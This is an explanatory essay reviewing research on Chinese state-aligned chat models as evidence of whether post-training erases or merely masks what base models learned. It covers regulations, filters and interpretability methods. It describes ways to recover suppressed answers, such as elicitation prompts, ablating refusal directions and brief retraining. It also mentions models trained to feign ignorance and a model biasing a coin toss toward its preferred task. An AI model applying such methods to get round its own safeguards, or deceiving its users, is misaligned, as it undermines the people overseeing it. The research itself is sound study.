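# State-aligned chat models as evidence on how deep post-training goes

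## How a state-aligned chat model is made

A state-aligned chat model is a language model whose developer has trained it to give answers that fit a government's positions on political subjects. Most of the ones researchers have studied are Chinese. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes an exchange with one of them, Alibaba's small model Qwen3-8B. When researchers asked it to explain the significance of 4 June 1989, the day the Chinese army cleared the protesters from Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not "provide information on this topic" and offered to help with history, culture or technology instead. Alibaba also publishes base models, which have had only the first and largest stage of training. A base model given such a question as plain text to continue tends to answer it.

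So the model stopped giving the answer somewhere between its base and chat versions. The later training may have replaced what the model had learned, so that no ordinary context brings it back (overriding), or the knowledge may still be there, with the later training only controlling when it shows (masking). Which of these happened, and how far, matters beyond Chinese politics because developers everywhere use the same kind of training to make their assistants behave well. Researchers who study hidden knowledge have often had to train a model to hide something first. Chinese developers had already done this for their own reasons, and in full-sized products, so *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses their models as test subjects.

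It helps to distinguish the facts a model retains, the stance it takes and the answer it gives by default. A model could retain a full account of how the protests ended but refuse at first to discuss them, then lean towards the government's version when a user presses it.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes text split into tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous corpus through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the corpus, where xₜ is the token at position t.

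Nobody labels this text as true or false. The model learns facts because they help it predict text. For example, a model trained on many accounts of 1989 is better at predicting the next one. The corpus also includes the government's account, and the model learns to continue that too. So a base model has a range of likely continuations rather than one settled stance, and the way a text begins strongly influences which one it produces.

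Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, describe the usual order. In supervised training, which comes first, the developer collects example conversations and trains the model to predict the assistant's side of them, using the same arithmetic as before. One example might pair a question about Tiananmen with a polite refusal. Then comes preference or reinforcement training, in which the model writes its own answers, a human rater or an automatic scorer grades them, and the training makes highly graded answers more probable. A scorer that marks down departures from the government's line will push the model towards refusal or towards official framing, in which the model addresses the question but repeats the government's account. This can happen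 even on questions for which nobody wrote an example.

A conversation reaches the model as one long text. The chat template is the set of special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. Post-training examples contain these markers, so they become a strong cue for assistant behaviour. A base model works without them and continues whatever text it receives. Users can also apply the template to a base model, as the sample code on Qwen's release page for Qwen3.5-9B-Base does, so researchers experimenting on a base model have to report which format they used.

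Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders with the hardware can run these open-weight models, inspect them and train them further. When a developer releases both the base model and the chat model, outsiders can also compare the model before and after post-training.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that represent each token at each layer as the model processes text. Each list is a point h in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction is a vector v in that space. If h·v is reliably high for politically sensitive questions and low for harmless ones, then v is a direction for political sensitivity. To read a property off h, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that is often just a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is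 present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers add the direction while the model runs (h + αv, where α sets the strength) or remove it (h − (h·v)v, for v of length one) and see whether the answer changes.

### Where a restriction can sit

A political restriction can come from the training text, from changes to the weights during post-training, or from a service filter, which is software around the model that blocks or deletes text. The three can look identical to the user.

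Service filters are the easiest to observe directly. In March 2025 Ablove and colleagues put 80 sensitive queries, each in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, to five Chinese chat services: Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. They intercepted the traffic between browser and server to see where the blocking took place. The services blocked some questions before any answer began, some web searches, and some model outputs, occasionally after a nearly complete answer had reached the user's machine. They blocked questions very consistently from one trial to the next, but outputs much less consistently.

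A content filter can make a model look ignorant. *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark of how completely models gather information on a subject, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B did poorly on Chinese history. The cause was Alibaba Cloud's content filter, so the result is not evidence about the model's weights. The filter blocked every step of the work on the politicians Jiang Zemin, Hu Yaobang and Li Peng, which left coverage at zero, and 97.9% of all the blocks the model ran into were in the Chinese history articles.

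Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware removes the platform's filter. Using a third-party host is less reliable. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) warns that hosts may add hidden instructions or serve a modified version of the model. In an early comparison, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, Yu (2024) put the same political statements to models on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, and on Chinese platforms. DeepSeek's answers favoured the Party in both places, which suggests that the bias is in the weights. Alibaba's Qianwen defended the mocking of national leaders as free speech on Hugging Face but was evasive on the Chinese platform. The platform's filter may explain the difference, but the two sites may also have run different versions of the model, and Qianwen sometimes changed its answer when Yu repeated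 the question.

The training text is harder to judge. If a developer removed every account of an event from it, the model would never learn of the event, and post-training would have nothing to override or mask. Ablove and colleagues consider full removal effectively impossible at the scale of modern corpora. But Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, point out that decades of online censorship have left some material, such as reports of protests, largely absent from Chinese-language text. Both can be right, because coverage varies by event. Foreign books, newspapers and encyclopaedias discuss the 1989 crackdown at length, so a corpus with much English in it will contain many accounts of it. If a local protest survives only in a few deleted posts, a model could be silent about it because it never learned of it.

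That leaves the weights after post-training, the only place where we can study what post-training did to what the model had already learned. The training text still matters because researchers must first show that the base model had the knowledge. The filter also matters, as a source of error.

### What the Chinese rules require

The basic regulation is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven state bodies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) issued and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Under Article 17, any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization"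 must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Penalties under Article 21 range from warnings to suspension of the service, with prosecution if the conduct is criminal.

Two of the duties concern training itself. Article 7 covers both pretraining and later training, and requires providers to use data from lawful sources and take measures to improve the data's "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity". Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the matter.

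Article 2 limits the Measures to services for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and institutes that develop models without offering them to that public. Pan and Xu read the Measures more broadly, as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release. On its face, the law regulates services, so a base model that a company posts as a file of weights is not the obvious target.

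The detailed requirements are in a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It followed a technical document from February 2024 and came into force on 1 November 2025. Its drafters include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek. The standard sets requirements for all three places where a restriction can be applied.

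Providers must sample each source of training text and drop any in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", then filter what remains. A source can be a whole web domain, so a large foreign reference site with a small share of pages on Chinese politics would presumably qualify, except for any pages the filter removed. Providers may use foreign data in "reasonable" combination with domestic data. The suggested pass mark for the filtered corpus is 96% clean in a sample checked by hand and 98% in a sample checked by software. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, the 2% allowed to fail would be about 200 billion tokens. Much of that could be copyright or privacy violations rather than political material, but these thresholds fall far short of guaranteeing that a model is never trained on the forbidden material.

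For the weights, the standard suggests fine-tuning on specially annotated safety data, and calls for targeted instruction tuning and reinforcement learning when problems turn up in service. It then sets tests for the result:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample per check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of generated content | 2,000 | 1,000 by hand, 1,000 by software | at least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
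| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as the model's direct output, before any other processing. As written, the requirement therefore means the restriction has to go into the model, and a provider that left the weights unchanged and relied on a keyword filter would not meet it.

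The questions that a model must not refuse, in the last row of the table, cover China's political system, its image, its ethnic groups, its history and its "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every question about Chinese politics would fail, so the easiest way to pass both kinds of test is probably to answer many political questions in officially acceptable terms. If so, the rules produce official framing as much as they produce refusals. However, CEIAS notes that the harmless test questions are not public and that the companies most likely write them, so a model can stay under the 5% ceiling and still refuse many innocent questions close to sensitive subjects.

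The standard requires providers to filter what users type, using keywords, classifiers or other means, and to suspend users who keep entering forbidden material. Its reference annex describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Providers can add a new name or slogan to the filter within the week. Retraining the model takes longer, which may be one reason they use a filter as well as training.

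### Enforcement

Registration has grown quickly. Yu counted 40 approved models and applications in early 2024, and Pan and Xu give the regulator's figure of 238 filings for that year. CEIAS reports that 611 services and 306 apps had registered by November 2025. The regulator also tests models itself. Pan and Xu quote an account from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, of specialised teams auditing models with "a strong focus on ensuring high rates of appropriate responses" to politically sensitive queries. The regulator's pressure has varied, though. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) describe policy as alternating between control and growth, depending on how the leadership thinks China's technology and economy are doing.

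On 30 April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration opened a three-month campaign against the abuse of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* (2025) reports that the authorities removed over 3,500 products and 960,000 pieces of content in the first phase. But that phase mainly targeted face-swapping, voice cloning and missing labels on synthetic media, so the totals are weak evidence about political training. According to the passages that Pan and Xu translate from the regulator's own report, the developer BaiChuan gave up questionable data sources and set strict rules for collecting web text, while the security company 360 and another firm, DeepInsight, improved the recognition models that block political and pornographic material. BaiChuan's changes affect its training text, and the other two companies appear to have worked on filters. None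 of this shows that the regulator ordered a change to a chat model's post-training, although its audits of answers would give a company good reason to make one.

The pressure has continued with a four-month campaign that began in April 2026. It also covers the registration and safety review of large models, as Xinhua reported in *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration named Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiyu and DeepSeek in the first results in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026).

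Pan and Xu note that their comparison of Chinese and foreign models is observational and cannot establish that the rules caused the behaviour. A version of ChatGLM from before the Measures took effect refused far less often than the later Chinese models in their sample, which suggests a link, but this compares one model with three, from different companies. For the question of overriding and masking, the motive matters less than the fact that somebody trained the restriction in.

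The same method would work for any government with power over a domestic developer, but there is little documentation from outside China. Pan and Xu found that scholars had paid relatively little attention to state mandates as a source of bias in language models, and they count China among the few countries besides the United States that can build such models from scratch. China is also the country where outsiders can compare the rules, the tests and the model weights.

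## What overriding and masking would each predict

Developers trained the restriction into the model, but that doesn't establish what happened to the knowledge and dispositions it already had. Post-training may have replaced them (overriding) or only hidden them in some contexts (masking). A third possibility is that the model learned several dispositions in pretraining, including a tendency to write about Chinese politics as the government does, and post-training strengthened that one until it was dominant. The model would then lean towards the official account in many contexts, including ones it wasn't trained for.

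Post-training could affect facts and stance differently. If it had overridden the facts about 4 June, a chat model could not give the sequence of events unless the context already contained it. If it had only masked them, the model would still give them in some contexts, perhaps when continuing a news report. Strengthening matters less for facts, except where accounts conflict, as they do on the number of dead. A model might retain several figures and produce the official one more often.

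If post-training overrode the base model's stance on the crackdown, the chat model would defend the crackdown, or decline to judge it, even when finishing a critic's essay. If post-training masked that stance, the model would judge the crackdown as the base model does whenever the chat format or the sensitive wording was missing. If post-training strengthened the official judgement, that judgement would be the most likely one in most settings, but the model would still write in another voice when the context clearly called for it.

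The default answer does not help much in choosing between the three hypotheses, because each is compatible with post-training having changed that answer and with the model refusing.

To show that a stance survived post-training, researchers have to find the earlier judgement across many contexts, about as often as in the base model, without telling the model whose voice to use. Recovering facts is not enough, because a model could describe the shootings accurately and still call them necessary for stability every time. Official framing may even depend on the facts, since a model needs some representation of the events to recognise a sensitive question, and of the critics' case to argue against it. A fierce denunciation written when a user asks the model to play a dissident is not enough either, because it shows only that the model can produce that voice.

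### A mixture of response patterns

A simple formula makes the difference clearer:

P(y | x) = Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(y | x)

Here x is the context (the question and everything before it) and y is a possible answer. Each pₖ is a pattern of responding, such as that of a foreign newspaper or a government spokesman. The weight wₖ(x) is that pattern's share of the mixture given the context, and the shares add up to one. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) uses such a mixture to prove that if an unwanted pattern keeps any share and is distinct enough from the rest, some prompt will bring it out.

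Masking changes the shares wₖ but not the patterns pₖ. It lowers the newspaper's share only where a trigger is present, such as the chat template together with a sensitive topic. Strengthening also changes the shares, but it raises the spokesman's share nearly everywhere. Overriding changes the patterns, so that even the newspaper pattern no longer gives the factual answer.

As an illustration, suppose a model gives either a factual or an official answer. The log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the factual answer's probability to the official answer's, so the model gives the factual answer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ).

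- Before post-training the log-odds are +2, and 88% of answers are factual.
- After post-training they are −4, and 1.8% are.
- A context worth +5, perhaps a half-finished encyclopaedia article, brings them to +1, and 73% are.

Overriding predicts that no context will elicit the factual answer unless the context contains it. Post-training would have removed the answer from the newspaper pattern too, so giving that pattern a larger share would not bring the answer back.

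The example also shows why failing to draw out an answer is weak evidence. A context that added only 2 to the log-odds would bring them to −2, or 12% factual answers, and a researcher who sampled ten answers would get no factual ones more than a quarter of the time. Success is better evidence if the prompt did not supply the answer and the answer was hard to guess.

A weakness of the formula is that there are many ways to split any distribution into patterns. The formula becomes testable only when researchers take the patterns from the base model and check whether they remain in the chat model.

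There is some mathematical reason to expect shifts in log-odds rather than erasure. In reinforcement training, developers often also penalise the model for drifting from its starting distribution π, with a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the ideal result is the starting distribution reweighted by reward. In the form that *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves, it is

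π*(y) ∝ π(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the reward for answer y. It follows that the log-odds between two answers move by the difference in their rewards divided by β. The shift of −6 in the example would take a reward gap of 6β. No finite reward brings a probability to zero.

This result describes the ideal endpoint, which real training only approximates. The starting distribution is usually the model after supervised training, which may already have lost something. Even training that mostly masks will change the patterns a little, as well as their shares. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) works out the case where a model's rewards form two bell curves. Reweighting by reward changes each curve's share and also raises its average by its variance divided by β.

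### How superficial is post-training?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that post-training mainly selects among things a model has already learned. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *LIMA*, arguing that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches them "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They trained a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only six of the ten malicious ones. If political refusals generalize as easily, a developer would not need many examples of them.

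Such ratings reward style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of a Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The maths copy got 46.5% of a school maths test right and the LIMA copy 14.7%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with thousands more. Post-training also helped models learn facts about events that came after their pretraining text. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis was "at best, an over-simplification". If post-training can add new facts, it might also be able to overwrite old ones.

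Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to isolate and measure the superficial part. They froze every layer of a Llama 2 base model except the last, which turns activations into a score for each possible next token. They then adjusted that layer until the base model's predictions matched the chat model's as closely as possible. Only the frozen layers relate tokens to one another, so the adjustment can only change which words come out. The adjustment reproduced all of the chat model's improvement in avoiding unsafe and toxic answers, and on average 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of that in maths. It worked best on roughly the first ten tokens of an answer.

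That makes masking more plausible for refusals, which a model's first few words can determine, than for several paragraphs of official framing. But the experiment only shows that a shallow change is enough to imitate the chat model's safe answers, and the actual post-training may have gone deeper.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to tie superficiality to the last layer. They ask instead how much information someone would have to add to a model to get a given performance out of it. Formally, the complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ with access to θ:

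C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with θ ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. With a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), the pretrained Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% on school maths, where none of the pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% unaided. After post-training, a much shorter program was enough for good performance. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score, while after post-training anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of this difference may be because SmolLM3's post-training had included the training data for the same maths test.

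One could apply this measure to censorship, with T as the task of answering the suppressed questions and θ as the chat model. Masking predicts that restoring the answers will take about as many bits as a prompt contains, while overriding predicts that it will take about as many as teaching the material to a model that never had it. Unlike the two labels, the measure would also allow for cases in between. However, every measured length is an upper bound, because a shorter program may exist that nobody has found. Finding a short program would therefore demonstrate masking, but failing to find one would only make overriding more likely.

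### Springing back and wearing away

If post-training is shallow, a little further training should undo it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, state this as a theorem about "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to its pretraining distribution. They treat a language model as a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also compress it well. Let D₁ be a large dataset (pretraining), D₂ a small one (alignment) and D₃ a much smaller one that someone adds later. Let γ₁ and γ₂ be the normalised rates at which the model compresses D₁ and D₂, with k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. When k is very large and l very small,

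dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

Adding new data disturbs the model's fit to the alignment data k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, up to a constant factor, where k is the ratio of pretraining data to alignment data. If there were a thousand times as much pretraining text as alignment text, the model would lose its fit to the alignment text roughly a thousand times faster than its fit to the pretraining text.

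The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, so the order of training has no effect, even though order distinguishes post-training from pretraining. Tokens are binary, and the model captures the tree of possible texts perfectly down to a certain depth and nothing below it. The probabilities in each dataset follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters, which Ji and colleagues name as the main theoretical limitation. They also assume that the datasets are independent. That is doubtful for state-aligned models, because the government's account appears in both the pretraining text and the post-training examples. A model that returned to its pretraining distribution would therefore still reproduce some official framing.

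Their experiments do not depend on the proof. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training lost their safety faster at first, before the decline levelled off. The effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. They also saved checkpoints during training and found it easier to train a model back towards an earlier checkpoint than forward to a later one. This held in every comparison, though in one the training losses were almost identical, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. All these training runs were short by commercial standards, which may matter a lot.

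Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that fine-tuning removes a behaviour quickly and the representations behind it much later. They trained small models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules in their output but could still interpret them in context, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. A model trained on English and French and then on English alone stopped writing French well before 100 steps. It could recover its French almost at once until about step 100, after which relearning was much harder.

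Suppression comes from updates that push the parameters in the same direction. After t steps at learning rate η (which sets the size of each update), the parameters have moved by about ηt, so the time required is proportional to 1/η. Erasure comes from random noise in the updates, which partly cancels, so the parameters move by only about η√t and the time required is proportional to 1/η². With a learning rate ten times smaller, suppression would take ten times as long and erasure a hundred times as long.

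So a model could go from masked to overridden just because its developer kept training it. It is uncertain how far this applies to commercial chat models. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised training, mostly on narrower data rather than data that contradicted what the model had learned. In two larger coding models, they saw the same separation only in limited cases.

### Selecting a character

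Strengthening also has theoretical support. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of training in which features that are absent when post-training starts stay absent, so post-training has to work with the features already present. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites findings that reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours the solution closest to the base model. If real models behave this way, post-training can most easily produce official answers by building on the official text they have already learned.

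*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a fuller version of this idea. It proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, each training example moves the Assistant towards the sort of character who would have written it. A model trained on a spokesman's answers about Taiwan should therefore move towards a spokesman's attitudes on subjects the training didn't cover. Marks and colleagues also expect that training a model to refuse by falsely claiming ignorance makes it more willing to lie, while training it to decline openly does not.

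Marks and colleagues have evidence that trained preferences reach beyond the assistant's turn. In one test, they wrote part of a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 either a task it favoured or a harmful one, depending on a coin toss, and had the model finish the message. The model made the coin land on the side for the favoured task 88% of the time and on the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model mostly stayed near 50%. A mask tied strictly to the chat template would not bias the user's turn in this way. But when Marks and colleagues removed the chat formatting altogether, the models' continuations usually looked much like a base model's.

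They think the strictest form of the theory, in which fine-tuning only reweights what pretraining learned, is somewhat too strong. They also cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training teaches anything new. Models struggle to learn unfamiliar ciphers, but small models seem to have learned difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

### The natural experiment and its confounders

A natural experiment needs a treatment that someone applied for their own reasons, here political post-training, a comparison group that is otherwise alike, and the same measurement for both. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) has a good control. It compares two versions of the open model OLMo 2, only one of which had trained on certain documents. Both then went through post-training with the same data, order, settings and random seeds, and nine tenths of the raw statistical trace of the documents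 survived it. Outsiders cannot run this kind of comparison on Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models because they lack a second copy with the same post-training minus its political part, so they have to use four weaker comparisons.

Comparing a base model with its chat version is the most direct test, because both come from the same developer and share most of their training. The comparison is confounded by the rest of post-training, which introduces the chat format, general safety training and a new style at the same time. The end of pretraining can also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two branches of a small OLMo model, one pretrained on ordinary web text for its final 500 million tokens and the other on safety data. After identical post-training, the safety branch lost less of its tendency to refuse, although it had not been more likely to refuse beforehand.

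Asking one model both sensitive questions and matched harmless ones holds the model constant. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models shrank on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain the gap. The confounder is the pretraining text, which may cover sensitive events less well or with more slant, especially if developers filtered it. Refusals can also spread to the supposedly harmless questions.

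Comparisons between Chinese and foreign developers are again confounded by the training text, and also by language. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that further pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated media made an open-weight model more positive about China's institutions and leaders, and that commercial models are more positive in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, names GPT-4o and Claude Opus among the models that gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese. So foreign models are not an untreated group, even though no Chinese regulator told their developers what to train.

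Comparing models from before and after the 2023 rules is confounded by other changes over time. Models grew and developers changed their methods between the two periods, and Chinese internet companies were censoring long before the rules. But Pan and Xu wrote their 145 questions in June 2023, two months before the rules took effect, so they could not have picked them to suit the models that followed.

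Combining comparisons removes some of these problems. Suppose that a base model answers 80% of sensitive questions and 85% of matched ones, and the chat model 20% and 90%. Post-training changed the first figure by −60 points and the second by +5, so the effect specific to sensitive questions is −65. This cancels whatever post-training does equally to both kinds, though not a general caution that falls harder on political topics. But it still only measures the effect on default answers. To distinguish between the hypotheses, researchers have to look for the missing knowledge and dispositions in other ways:

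| Evidence | Overriding | Masking | Strengthening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models before post-training | Facts present; official voice may be rare | Facts present; official voice may be rare | Facts present; official voice already likely in some contexts |
| Default answers | Refusals, official framing or errors | Refusals or official framing, with a sharp edge around trained topics | Mostly official framing, fading gradually into untrained topics |
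| Leaks and unrelated tasks | No suppressed facts appear | Facts and earlier judgements appear where the trigger is missing | Facts appear, but so does an official leaning |
| Elicitation that does not supply the answer | Nothing better than guessing | Facts and earlier stance both return | Facts return easily; earlier stance returns when the context calls for it |
| Model internals | Probes find no trace of the facts | Earlier representations intact, plus a narrow mechanism that detects the topic | Earlier representations intact, with those of the official voice more active |
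| Activation interventions | Removing the refusal leaves errors or inventions | Removing it restores answers like the base model's | Removing it leaves official framing |
| Retraining and compression | Recovery costs as much as fresh teaching | A few examples restore the old answers; quantization might too | A few examples restore the facts; the stance moves back more slowly |
| Changed pretraining data | Little effect on the final model | Decides what elicitation can recover | More official text gives a stronger official stance after the same post-training |

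## What the models had learned before post-training

The natural experiment only works if the models had learned the suppressed material before post-training began. The most direct check is to see what a Chinese developer's base model writes about the events its chat version avoids. In 2026, the pseudonymous blogger s314 ran this check on the base model of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B as part of *What political censorship looks like inside an LLM's weights (Qwen 3.5)*, which is mostly about the chat model's internals.

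### One base model, two formats

When s314 gave the base model plain text to continue, the model's answers were accurate on every Chinese political topic tried. These included Tiananmen, the "Tank Man" who blocked a column of tanks the day after the crackdown, and the alleged harvesting of organs from imprisoned followers of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. s314 also calls the answers "Western-framed", which describes their stance rather than their accuracy, but it doesn't separate the two. China's government denies the organ harvesting, for example, so whether an answer about it counts as accurate depends partly on who is judging.

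The results were different when s314 questioned the same base model inside the chat template. The model already gave state-aligned framing on Xi Jinping and on how China is governed, and its answers on Tiananmen were mixed. The weights were the same in both tests, so the change of format must account for the difference.

This evidence is thin because s314 did not count how often the base model gave each kind of answer. A model that went wrong a quarter of the time would still give ten accurate answers in a row in about 6% of tests (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056), and "mixed" could mean almost any proportion. When Hacker News readers complained that the post read like a language model's work, s314 replied that the text had been produced from the raw results with several AI prompts, and claimed to have checked it against the experimental output. But the base model is public, so anyone with suitable hardware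 can repeat the test and count the answers.

It would be worth counting the base model's factual answers in each format, because the choice of format changes how much of the censorship a researcher attributes to post-training. Suppose a base model answers 95% of sensitive questions factually in plain text and 60% inside the template, while the chat model answers 10% factually inside the template. Comparing the base model in plain text with the chat model gives a drop of 85 points, of which 35 come from the format. Comparing both models inside the template gives a drop of 50 points. The second comparison is cleaner because it holds the format constant, but it could understate the developer's influence if the base model's official answers come from an earlier round of chat training.

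### How official answers get into a base model

The effect of the template suggests that the model learned these answers from something that looked like a chatbot conversation. State media seems a less likely source, even though Chinese web text contains so much of it. A model that had simply absorbed official newspapers should also lean towards them when it continues plain text, and s314 describes the opposite.

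Qwen3.5-9B-Base has probably trained on such conversations. Its release page describes the model as "pre-trained only" but adds that the developers trained the template's special markers so that users could fine-tune the model efficiently. A model learns what a marker means by training on text that contains it, so some of the pretraining text was presumably in Qwen's chat format. The page also lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", though Qwen may have copied that line from the chat model's page. One developer who wanted a clean starting point asked Qwen to explain the discrepancy and to say whether the base model had received any instruction tuning, preference training or safety alignment.

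An older generation of models is better documented. According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2, quoted in comments on Kissane and colleagues' post *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024), the pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data". Alibaba also used existing Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and write new pretraining text. DeepSeek may do something comparable. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes adding agentic data, which usually means records of models carrying out tasks with tools, during "mid-training", the stage between general pretraining and post-training.

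Synthetic text can carry one generation's post-training into the next generation's pretraining. An already censored model will tend to write about Chinese politics the way it was trained to, and if it is used to grade web pages for quality, it may mark down pages critical of the government. How often either happens is unclear, since developers may use synthetic text mainly for subjects like mathematics and code. Still, earlier post-training may already have had a small effect on the base model in this natural experiment.

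Chatbot answers can also get into pretraining data by accident, because people have posted many of them online since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. To test how often base models already refuse harmful requests as chatbots do, Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and counted the answers that opened with a stock refusal such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and their chat versions refused 90%. Both averaged 3% on harmless requests. The Qwen base model could use Qwen's chat template, but the Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense when given Gemma's template. The refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models often sounded like a chat model's, and in each the same internal direction controlled refusal before and after chat training.

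LLaMA 1 complicates this explanation. Its pretraining text predates ChatGPT, but it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, and some gave inability as the reason, whereas its chat version moralised at length. Kissane and colleagues' best guess is that people on the internet very often write that they can't help with something because they don't know how. A follow-up test in the comments used Pythia 12B, a base model trained on an open corpus called the Pile. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt opened with a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these later refusals gave inability as the reason.

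So a conversational format can bring out refusals even in a model that wasn't trained on ChatGPT transcripts, and a base model's refusals inside the template are poor evidence of contamination. Official framing is harder to explain by the format alone. Ordinary people often decline requests, but there is no particular reason that playing a polite assistant would lead a model to praise China's system of government, unless the assistants in its training text did so. Alternatively, questions and answers about Xi on the Chinese web may come largely from official sources, such as press briefings, so that any question-and-answer format would bring out the official framing. One could test this by replacing Qwen's special markers with plain labels like those in the Pythia test. If the official framing disappeared, Qwen's own conversation data would be the likely source.

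Under either explanation, the assistant was already likely to use the official voice on some topics, and post-training could strengthen it. In the mixture formula, the template would raise that voice's share wₖ(x) before political post-training began.

### What developers filter out

The opposite worry is that developers removed the critical accounts before pretraining. Chinese rules tell them to filter their training data, and the first detailed instructions came in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Its limit of 5% illegal content per source was already in the October 2023 draft, according to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*. The document also set the criteria for the security assessment under the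 Interim Measures, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A company that wanted to register a chat service therefore had a reason to filter its corpus well before the national standard replaced the document in 2025.

That standard, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, explicitly counts pretraining text as training data, so the duty to filter covers it. The political risks it lists are much the same as the content the Interim Measures ban, and most of them describe how a text treats a subject, not the subject itself. A classifier that followed the list closely would presumably drop a dissident's essay on 1989 and keep an official history. The model would still learn that something happened, but mostly in the government's words. The standard also allows keyword filtering, which is cruder. It recommends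 at least 200 keywords for each political risk, and a filter that deleted every page containing one of them would remove the official history too, so the model might not learn about the event at all.

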